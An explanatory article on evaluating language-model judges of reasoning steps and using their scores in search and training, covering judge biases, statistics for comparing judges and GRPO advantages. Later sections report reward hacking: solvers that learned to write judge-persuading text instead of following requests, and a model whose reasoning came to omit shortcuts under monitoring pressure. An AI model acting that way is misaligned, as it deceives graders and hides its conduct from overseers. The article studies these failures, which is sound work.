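Some judges favour whichever option comes first in the prompt. Suppose a judge compares two candidate next steps and picks the better one 80% of the time when that step comes first, but only 60% when it comes second. If the order is random, the judge's overall accuracy is 70%, which hides the preference. If the software always puts the newest candidate second, the judge will be biased against new candidates.

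Running each comparison again with the order reversed reveals position bias, because a judge without it picks the same step both times. The order of the possible labels can similarly affect a judge that reads one step at a time, so Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the options for their language-model judges. Shuffling cancels the effect on average but doesn't measure it, so their results don't show whether stronger judges are less affected. Judging everything in both orders doubles the cost of a cheap judge, but most stronger judges still cost far more.

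Longer answers are often better, so a judge that favours them does well, except when a wrong answer is long. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) adjusted five judges' scores according to response length. This broke ties and slightly improved the judges' choices, but among pairs with different scores, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points, so length was a poor guide to quality.

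To check a step judge, a developer can pad some wrong steps with true but useless remarks. If a judge rejects "So w = 6" in the rectangle example but accepts "30 is an even number, so w = 6", it is responding to the padding. A stronger judge may help a little, as GPT-6 did in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Preference for a model's own output

A judge may favour text from its own model family because the style is familiar or because it would have made the same mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to difficult questions. Nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were wrong answers that it accepted. The researchers suggest that it may have favoured another Gemini model's work. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote every answer, so Gemini 3.7 Flash might accept wrong answers from any model just as readily.

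Separating the two explanations requires two solvers and two judges. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of the wrong steps from its own family's solver and 25% of those from another family's. The first solver's mistakes may be harder to spot. If a judge unrelated to either solver accepts 30% of the first solver's wrong steps and 28% of the second's, the difference in difficulty explains about 2 of the 15 points, and the other 13 look like favouritism.

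A larger judge from the same family does not reliably fix the problem, as Lu and colleagues' results suggested. Switching to another family is a better first step and may not cost more.

### Credit for fluent but wrong work

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found that judges of mathematical answers tend to favour the stronger solver even when its answer is wrong. Simple features of the text, such as its parts of speech, alone predicted 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. This suggests that judges rely partly on style, but doesn't prove it, because strong solvers write differently and are right more often, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable from style.

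Planting errors is a more direct check. A developer can take a correct solution to the rectangle problem, change "w = 5" to "w = 6", carry the mistake through to the end and leave the wording alone. The text stays fluent, and the developer knows where the first error is, so nobody has to label it. Planted errors are probably easier to find than a strong solver's own mistakes, so a judge that misses them is inadequate, and one that catches them still needs testing on real steps.

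A stronger judge helps here if it can do the mathematics that the cheap judge skips, although less so with strong solvers.

### Unstable verdicts

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same text. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items, the two verdicts matched on 71. If each item has one right answer, at least one verdict is wrong on each of the 11 items where they differ. The error rate averaged over the two runs is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, or 6.7%. This check needs no labels, so it is a good one to run first.

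Stability doesn't show that a judge is accurate, though. Perplexity's Decider, an open decision model, gave identical verdicts and probabilities on every repeated item in the same study, but on a set of essays by English learners it matched the human ratings only about half the time.

With more than two runs, a developer can measure agreement using the percentage of verdicts that agree and Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to any number of raters. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) uses both measures.

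Instability can also make a change of settings look more important than it is. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, switching between low and default reasoning effort changed 13.5% of verdicts on ambiguous items but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. Neither effect was statistically significant, and repeating the runs at one setting might have changed as many verdicts. Measuring this variation first helps avoid mistaking it for an improvement from a new prompt or a higher effort setting.

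Stronger judges do seem to be steadier, as Naik and colleagues found with proofs.

### Errors that judges share

Comparing two judges' verdicts won't reveal an error they share. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and counted how often other judges gave the same wrong answer. To estimate how often this would happen if the errors were independent, they measured how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label.

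| Judges compared with Jev | Repeated its error | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Three inexpensive models | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| The same models at high reasoning effort | 97.2% | 51.2% |
| A more expensive model from each company | 94.8% | 52.0% |

Neither more reasoning nor a more expensive model made much difference. The comparison doesn't include flagship models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have done better. Some of the errors are also debatable. Of the 72 errors on datasets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed.

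Judges may also share errors because nobody has told them the convention that human raters use. On the learners' essays, 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three inexpensive models almost never gave labels that high. The judges had the researchers' own version of the criteria instead of the benchmark's original instructions, which the raters had. This explanation is tentative, but clearer criteria are easy to try.

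Shared errors also make it risky to take labels from models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff labelled 553 of their 600 items with the verdict that at least 90% of their judge set-ups agreed on. If nearly all the judges made the same mistake on an item, that mistake was treated as the correct label. The reported average accuracy of 96.5% may therefore be too high.

To check whether the cheap judge and the stronger judge make the same errors, a developer needs human labels. The useful number is the share of the cheap judge's errors that the stronger judge repeats.

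### Missing information

A judge can't detect a contradiction with text it wasn't given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that the passages it found didn't give one. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When also given the passages, it identified one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

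Three researchers at the company Hosho tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges on 1,100 claims with human labels. Giving the judges the source document raised balanced accuracy by about 20 points, from between 56.5% and 58.7% to between 77.5% and 79.5%. The choice of judge changed accuracy by about two points, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest.

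Some of the paper's other results are less reliable because they depend on how the team matched a judge's complaints to human-marked errors. On one set of answers, access to the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when a small language model did the matching. When the team instead counted any overlap with the quoted text as a match, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. Step judges avoid this problem if they return the step number.

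For an agent, the source material includes the tool outputs, instructions and policies that its actions depend on. If the agent writes "the file has 12 rows", a judge that can't see the file has to guess whether that's true. Checking the agent's statements against one another doesn't replace access to the source. When Kumar and colleagues restricted a judge without the source to reporting errors that contradicted something else in the answer, it found 30% of the marked errors instead of 65%.

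Irrelevant context can also make a judge less reliable. When the team gave a judge the source for a different question, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It also found more of the real errors, but probably only because it complained about more of the text. A developer can check whether a judge uses its context by running it with the right context, the wrong context and none. If the results are similar, the judge isn't using the context.

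The judge may not need the full source. When it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source, and made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints by about 14% but lowered recall by half a point.

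A reference answer can't always replace the source. For questions with one correct answer, adding the reference to the source raised balanced accuracy by 5 points. For news summaries, adding a reference summary lowered it from 76.9% to 61.8%, because the judge rejected true sentences that weren't in the reference. Strict matching to reference points can similarly deny credit to a valid alternative solution.

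#### Why another study found that the judge mattered most

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found instead that the choice of model was the largest source of variation. But the two studies varied different things, and each identified the largest influence among those it varied. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the model, the prompt and the reasoning effort, and gave every judge the question, the answer and the verified correct answer. Kumar and colleagues withheld the most important information from some judges and compared only three models.

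They also measured different outcomes. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed the model, accuracy moved by only 1.2 points on average, but the kind of mistake changed a great deal. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, the few mistakes GPT-5.5 made were all rejecting right answers, while those Gemini 3.7 Flash made were all accepting wrong ones. The kind of mistake also varied with the prompt, with wrongly accepted answers making up 81% of mistakes under the shortest prompt and 52% under the longest.

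One of Kumar and colleagues' tests suggests how to reconcile the two findings. The judges' F1 scores for locating errors in an answer ranged from 0.19 to 0.22 without the source and from 0.34 to 0.48 with it. The choice of judge made little difference until the judges had the source. A developer should therefore make sure the judge has the information it needs before comparing models.

### A task on which strong models judged little better than chance

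Sometimes no document can supply what the judge is missing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. This resembles judging progress on an open problem, where nobody yet knows which direction will work.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then met two at a time to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident. It estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

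The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the strongest models on other tests. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too wide to rank the models. Still, doing well on other tests didn't make a model a reliable judge of these proposals. The models may also not have had a fair chance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* argues that neither the researchers nor Fable had the resources to form a considered opinion, estimating that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

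Two judges that both perform near chance would look equally good in a direct comparison, so a developer also has to set a minimum standard that each judge must meet.

### Comparing two judges on labelled steps

The test should use steps from the solver the developer runs, because a stronger solver makes different mistakes. The steps should cover easy and hard problems. If hard problems are rare, it makes sense to sample more of them and then weight the easy and hard results by their normal shares. For example, if the stronger judge leads by 1 point on easy steps and 6 points on hard ones, and 30% of steps are normally hard, its overall lead is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 points.

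Steps from the same attempt aren't independent, because a judge that misunderstands the attempt may get several of them wrong. If each attempt supplies m steps and the correlation between their results is ρ, the sample is worth

Effective number of steps = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 200 steps come from 20 attempts, 10 from each, and steps within an attempt have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 54 independent steps (200 / 3.7). Taking one step from each of 200 attempts avoids this correlation. If the judge has to label whole attempts, the developer can calculate the uncertainty by resampling attempts instead of steps.

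Two people should label each step independently, without seeing either judge's verdict, and then discuss their disagreements. Steps they can't settle are best reported separately. In Baig and colleagues' study, discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%.

Careful labels matter because random labelling mistakes make judges look more alike. If a share e of yes/no labels is wrong and these mistakes are unrelated to the judges' errors, then

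Observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 6 points between two judges looks like 4.8. Careless labelling can therefore make the cheap judge seem close enough when it isn't.

Both judges then label the same steps, with the same context and criteria. The developer decides beforehand how much worse the cheap judge can be. If the plausible range for the gap between the judges lies entirely below this margin, the cheap judge is "non-inferior". Grayzel's five-point comparison of proof judges was this kind of test.

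Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes it too easy to pick one that the cheap judge passes. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge choosing their five-point margin afterwards. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their pass marks in advance, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met them. Their record was private, so outsiders can't verify it, but few researchers would report so many misses if they could adjust the pass marks later.

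#### An example with 200 steps

Suppose a developer sets a margin of five points and tests two judges on 200 steps from separate attempts.

| | Strong judge right | Strong judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge right | 160 | 8 | 168 |
| Cheap judge wrong | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The cheap judge is right on 84% of steps and the strong one on 87%, a gap of 3 points. Only the 22 steps where one judge is right and the other is wrong contribute to the gap. If b and c are the numbers of such steps in each direction, then

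Standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives a standard error of √(22 − 0.18) / 200, or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 4.6, so the strong judge could be from 1.6 points worse to 7.6 points better. Treating the judges as if they had labelled separate sets of steps would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so it is better to use the same steps for both.

The non-inferiority test needs only an upper limit, which is 3 + 1.645 × 2.3, or about 6.8 points. That is above the five-point margin, so the developer can't conclude that the cheap judge is close enough. The confidence interval also includes zero, so the developer can't conclude that the strong judge is better. Eleven of Rao and Callison-Burch's 27 comparisons between Jev and inexpensive language models were inconclusive in the same way.

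The overall gap can also hide a much larger one. Suppose 40 of the 200 steps are wrong.

| | Cheap judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps accepted, out of 160 | 146 | 146 |
| Wrong steps rejected, out of 40 | 22 | 28 |

The judges differ only in catching errors, where the strong judge leads by 15 points. Suppose it alone catches eight of the wrong steps and the cheap judge alone catches two. The same formula gives an interval from just above zero to about 30 points. McNemar's exact test gives 11%, the probability that a fair coin would split ten cases at least this unevenly. The two methods differ on whether the lead is significant because ten cases are too few for the formula to be reliable.

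Measuring this gap to within five points either way would take about 350 wrong steps, which means labelling about 1,750 steps in total at this error rate. The developer can label fewer steps by sampling more of them from failed attempts, as long as the results are weighted to correct for the oversampling. Labelling only the steps where the judges disagree would miss the errors they share.

In this example, both judges are wrong on the same 18 steps, so even perfect escalation, which always picks the right judge when either is right, would reach only 91% accuracy. The strong judge also misses 12 of the 40 incorrect steps. If the developer's minimum standard is to catch 80% of errors, neither judge looks adequate, and a larger sample to compare them would waste money.

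### Why a good correlation can hide bad choices

A judge can do well on a sample like this and still choose badly between attempts at the same problem. Suppose two attempts at an easy problem have true scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two attempts at a hard problem have 0.2 and 0.1. A judge gives both easy attempts 0.85 and both hard ones 0.15. Its scores correlate at 0.99 with the true ones, but they don't show which attempt at either problem is better.

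Landesberg found a less extreme version of this with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 scored four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores from an earlier project. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average score was subtracted to leave only differences between responses to the same prompt.

The practical question is how much better the judge's choices are than random ones:

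Recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average quality of the response chosen. Random choice gives a recovery of 0% and perfect choice gives 100%. GPT-5 reached 21%. It used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time.

Stronger judges can help with this. The table shows the results for five judges on 500 of the prompts.

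| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 was far ahead, but GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, did almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4. The reference scores only approximate true quality, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

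Easy comparisons make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at separating the similar responses. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where all the responses came from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

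Asking the judge to compare two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. That result comes from choosing between two responses, and some of the pairs were very easy. Four responses make six pairs to compare. In stricter tests that counted the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

These experiments used chatbot responses, but the same problem can arise with reasoning. Stephan and colleagues found that judges of mathematical answers could reliably tell which solver was better on average, but mostly failed to improve results when used to choose answers. A developer can't detect this problem with the sample of 200 steps, because those steps come from separate attempts. Anyone who plans to use the judge to choose between attempts needs a second sample with several attempts at each problem, and should report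 recovery on it.

### When to test again

A judge's results apply to a particular model, prompt, solver and kind of task. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) compared 11 language models with human annotators on 20 datasets. Reliability varied with the property the models judged, the annotators' expertise and whether a person or a model wrote the text.

Even a new rating scale can change which judge is best. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate the sentiment of sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison whenever they change the judge, the prompt, the labels or the scale.

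The judge can also change without the developer doing anything. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's requests used model names without a fixed version, so the same name could later refer to a different model. Regularly running the judge on the same set of about 100 labelled steps, kept aside for this purpose, can help detect such changes. If four verdicts usually change between runs and then 15 change, it is worth running a full test.

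A fixed set of labelled steps won't show that the solver has changed, so a new solver needs newly labelled steps. This is especially important when the solver is trained on the judge's scores, because it may learn to make the mistakes the judge misses.

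## Using judge scores in search and training

A judge can be accurate enough to measure a solver but still be a poor guide for improving one. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If it accepts 61% of a solver's attempts, the developer can find the solver's true success rate, p, by solving

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.61

This gives p = 60%. If the two rates hold for this solver, the correction works regardless of which wrong attempts the judge accepted, because the report uses only the total.

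In search and training, it matters which attempts the judge scores wrongly. Search generates many candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. Suppose a judge gives full marks to one wrong attempt in 100. That hardly changes an average, but if search generates 100 wrong attempts at a hard problem, the chance that at least one gets full marks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and search will choose that one. With ten attempts, the chance is under 10%, so a larger search can make the same judge less reliable.

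Training adds another problem, because the solver learns to produce more attempts like the one that got full marks by mistake. Researchers call raising reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring "reward hacking". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) names this as a key challenge in training solvers on step scores.

### Pruning partial solutions

Beam search uses a judge while the solver is still working. The solver writes several versions of the next step, the judge ranks the resulting prefixes, and the software drops the lowest-ranked ones. The solver then continues from the rest.

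In the rectangle example, a solver that has reached "6w = 30" might propose "so w = 5", "so w = 6" and "30 is an even number". If the judge keeps only the last two, the search loses its best prefix. It can still reach the right answer from the useless remark, but it can recover from "w = 6" only if the solver notices the mistake. If there is only one good prefix and the judge keeps it 95% of the time, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds of pruning. At 99% per round, the chance is 90%. Real searches often contain several good prefixes, so a single bad decision does less harm.

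*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges in this role. It used ten judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for judging, and solvers of similar sizes. The solver wrote ten versions of the next line of a mathematical solution or program, and the judge kept five. The solver then wrote two continuations of each, making ten candidates for the judge again. This continued for up to ten rounds.

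Nearly all the judges compared candidates two at a time. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so one problem could take 450 comparisons, while a model that scores each candidate separately would need 100 scores.

The team measured the benefit with a score called helpfulness. It works like recovery in the previous section, but instead of a random choice, its baseline is a greedy answer, in which the solver always writes the most probable next token. A negative value means the search did worse than the greedy answer. The table shows some of the averages, including those for choosing among ten finished answers. The tests with finished answers also covered instruction following.

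| Scorer | Finished answers | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 0.195 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

A process reward model with 7 billion parameters was the best scorer in beam search, ahead of judges ten times its size. It was trained on labels for individual steps, while none of the judges was designed to evaluate partial solutions. The researchers told the judges that a response might be unfinished, but they suspect the task was still too unfamiliar for the small ones. Having the solver finish each candidate before the judge read it helped seven of the ten judges in mathematics but only five in code.

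These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current reasoning judge would do. The mismatch between these scores and ordinary test results is likely to last longer. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge was only about 4 points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter one, but the larger judge was almost three times as helpful in beam search and more than four times as helpful with finished answers. RewardBench pairs answers from different solvers, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. Style is less useful in search, where the candidates come from the same solver.

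In mathematics, judges much smaller than the solver generally did more harm than good, and judges helped more as their size increased relative to the solver's. In code, using a larger judge did not reliably help. When the final answers to mathematics problems could be extracted and counted, no judge reliably did better than a majority vote, so developers should try voting first.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the judges' written feedback to the solver and asked it to revise its answer. Whichever judge wrote the feedback, revision failed to beat at least one of two alternatives, the greedy answer and choosing among ten samples. Judges sometimes praised wrong answers for being easy to follow. They also sometimes complained about the style of correct answers, which could lead the solver to replace them with wrong ones.

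#### Scoring text without writing a verdict

A large model can also guide a small solver without writing any judgment. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, had a small model propose several short chunks of text and used a larger model's probabilities to choose among them. Their better method scores each chunk as

Score = average log-probability under the large model − average log-probability under the small model

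The subtraction favours text that is more probable under the large model than under the small one. Suppose the tokens in one chunk have a typical probability of 0.8 under the large model and 0.6 under the small one. The chunk's score is log(0.8 / 0.6), or about 0.29. A chunk whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 under both models scores zero, so the method picks the first chunk, even though the second is more probable under the large model.

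The table compares this method with search guided by a 72-billion-parameter process reward model. The solver proposed 32 candidates in each round, and both methods intervened about equally often.

| Test set | Qwen 1.5B with reward model | Qwen 1.5B with Qwen 32B | Llama 1B with reward model | Llama 1B with Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.5% | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| MATH | 69.8% | 69.6% | 46.8% | 46.2% |
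| Minerva Math | 32.4% | 39.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% |
| AMC23 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| AIME24 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 10.0% |

An ordinary language model matched or beat the trained reward model on almost every problem set, without any step labels. The last two sets contain only 40 and 30 problems, so the differences on them are less certain.

The method is biased toward longer steps, which got higher scores even after Chegini and Feizi averaged over their length. If they had let the solver propose natural steps, the search would have tended to choose the longest. They avoided this by cutting the text into chunks of 20 or 50 tokens, which makes the candidates comparable but can split a step in the middle.

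The same kind of score worked badly on finished answers. When complete solutions to the MATH problems were chosen by the large model's probabilities, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of solutions grew. Chegini and Feizi attribute this to choosing too late, when every solution may already contain an early mistake. That explains why choosing late helps less, but not why accuracy fell with more solutions, since a larger set is at least as likely to contain a right answer. A more likely reason is that the larger set also contained more wrong answers with high scores.

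Guiding a small model with a large one doesn't always beat using the large model directly. A 7-billion-parameter solver guided by a 72-billion-parameter model came within 0.4 points of the larger model's own average accuracy but did not exceed it. The larger model also had to process every candidate, so whether guidance saves money depends on how much less it costs to process text than to generate it on the developer's hardware.

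### How scores become training updates

GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares several attempts at the same problem. If r is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

Advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows how three judges score four attempts at the rectangle problem from 0 to 9, with the advantage in brackets.

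| Attempt | Useful judge | Constant judge | Nearly constant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 50 in three lines | 9 (+1.30) | 9 (0) | 8 (−1.73) |
| Derives 50 but skips a line | 7 (+0.65) | 9 (0) | 9 (+0.58) |
| Divides wrongly and answers 72 | 2 (−0.97) | 9 (0) | 9 (+0.58) |
| Stops at "6w = 30" | 2 (−0.97) | 9 (0) | 9 (+0.58) |

The constant judge gives every attempt the average score, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing. (The standard deviation is also zero, but training software usually adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Adding an outcome reward restores the training signal, but the judge's constant score still cancels out, so the developer would get the same update without paying for a judge.

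The nearly constant judge is worse. It takes one point off the best attempt, perhaps because the solution is so short. Dividing by the small standard deviation then turns that point into the largest penalty in the table. A judge that rarely distinguishes between attempts can therefore have a large, misleading effect when it does. Leaving out the division, as Fu and colleagues did for their progress rewards, avoids amplifying such small differences.

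Training and reporting therefore require different things from a judge. If a judge gives every attempt two points too many, the reported average is too high, but the advantages used in training don't change. A judge that is right on average but can't separate attempts at the same problem is adequate for reporting an average but not for computing advantages.

#### A judge that gave almost everything full marks

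Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, found an almost constant judge in practice. They trained one model to write a plan for solving a problem and used a second, frozen model to turn the plan into an answer. The reward for a plan was

Reward = 0.5 × outcome reward + 0.5 × quality score × uplift

The uplift is how much the plan raised the second model's success rate compared with having no plan. The team took the quality score from either a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged versions of it or a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B, that used the same criteria.

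The prompted judge gave the top score to 573 of the 600 plans the team logged. The table shows average success on four sets of programming tests.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.5% |
| Outcome only | 52.3% |
| Outcome, with the prompted judge's score × uplift | 51.5% |
| Outcome, with the trained model's score × uplift | 54.9% |

The prompted judge's scores were so uniform that its half of the reward was almost entirely the uplift. The full reward could still vary, unlike with the constant judge in the table of four attempts. The prompted judge's result was 0.8 points below that of the outcome reward alone, which is too small a gap to show that the judge did harm. Comparing it with the trained model is more useful. That model had learned from good and flawed reasoning about the same problem, and its result was 3.4 points higher than the prompted judge's.

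A developer can catch this problem before training by having the judge score a few groups of attempts and counting how many groups have identical scores. In this experiment, 95.5% of plans got the top score. If scores were independent, all eight plans in a group would get the top score about 69% of the time.

### Training against reasoning and non-reasoning judges

A judge can fail in training even when its scores vary and agree well with a stronger judge's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used general instructions, such as requests for essays, which have no final answer that a program can check. Their judges scored whole responses, not steps.

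The reference judge, gpt-oss-120B at high reasoning effort, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The team used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, then improved through reinforcement learning.

The team used these judges to train three solvers with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 updates. To reduce ties, it averaged each judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a probability of 0.9 for a score of 9 and 0.1 for a score of 8 gives 8.9. At regular intervals, the training judge and the reference judge scored the solvers' responses to 1,000 new instructions.

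With non-reasoning judges of every size, most solvers eventually got the maximum score from the judge used to train them. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. Penalising the solver for moving too far from its original behaviour didn't prevent it either.

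The solvers trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to do far better. Their scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the reference judge before being used to train any solver. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea behind kappa to numerical scores, and 100 means perfect agreement.

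| Training judge | Agreement | Solvers' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the reference judge | 85.1 | Failed to stay high |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The agreement scores would not have predicted these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter one with reasoning, but it was much worse for training. The agreement scores of the two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point, but training with them led to opposite results.

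#### What the high scores concealed

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the apparent success was another form of reward hacking. The Llama solver trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. In the 100 examples the team inspected, it consistently wrote text designed to get a judge to give its response full marks. The reference judge still gave high scores after the team changed its instructions to target this behaviour.

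The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama solver scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on a set of difficult instructions, but another version of the solver, trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of responses, reached 86.2%. The solvers trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the effect also depends on the solver.

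The gains therefore held up under a new judge, scoring method and instructions, but not when a person read the responses. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120B both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company would have been a tougher check. The small judges may also have learned some of the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. That would explain why the solvers didn't fool the reference judge when the small judges had learned without imitating it, but the team didn't test this directly.

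#### The cost of reasoning during training

The team also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate the reference judge at lower reasoning efforts.

| Reasoning effort | Agreement with reference judge | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.9 | 43 |
| Medium | 86.0 | 200 |
| High | 89.3 | 982 |

Solvers trained with the low-effort judge had the most severe reward hacking, as measured by the reference judge. The medium-effort judge gave better results, and the high-effort judge gave the best results on average. However, the high-effort judge's best result came from a solver that had learned to deceive both that judge and the reference judge, which weakens the case for using more reasoning.

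The high-effort judge used almost five times as many reasoning tokens as the medium-effort one. In the main experiments, the reasoning judges ran on four machines with eight GPUs each, the same number used to train the solver. Comparing pairs of responses made training about six times slower still.

Judging steps might limit some of this reward hacking. A solver that writes persuasive text instead of a solution reaches no reference points if the judge matches steps to them strictly, and it fails any check of the final answer. But a step judge also reads text that the solver controls. Proofs and open-ended agent tasks often have no final check, and Liu and colleagues' findings are most relevant to those tasks.

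### When training changes what the solver writes

Rewarding or penalising written reasoning can also make it less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which the model's written reasoning could affect its reward. Google used the run to estimate how often such a model takes shortcuts (ways to get a high reward without doing the task as intended) without mentioning them.

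During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that were missing from its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while those left out rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

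The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The result doesn't show that every reward for reasoning steps has this effect. Rewarding a correct derivation of "w = 5" gives the solver less incentive to hide anything than penalising it for saying that it guessed.

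Even so, the result suggests that training a solver on a step judge's scores is risky. If people rely on the solver's private reasoning to detect misconduct, it is safer to score only the solver's actions and the solution it presents. A judge can still read the reasoning and report what it finds, as long as its findings don't affect the reward.

### Safeguards during training

When a program can check the final answer, the developer should keep that check in the reward. Han and colleagues' success rate fell 2.2 points when they rewarded plans only for quality and uplift, because a plan can raise the second model's chance of success and still lead to a wrong program. Fu and colleagues' progress rewards on long arithmetic problems also depended heavily on the outcome reward.

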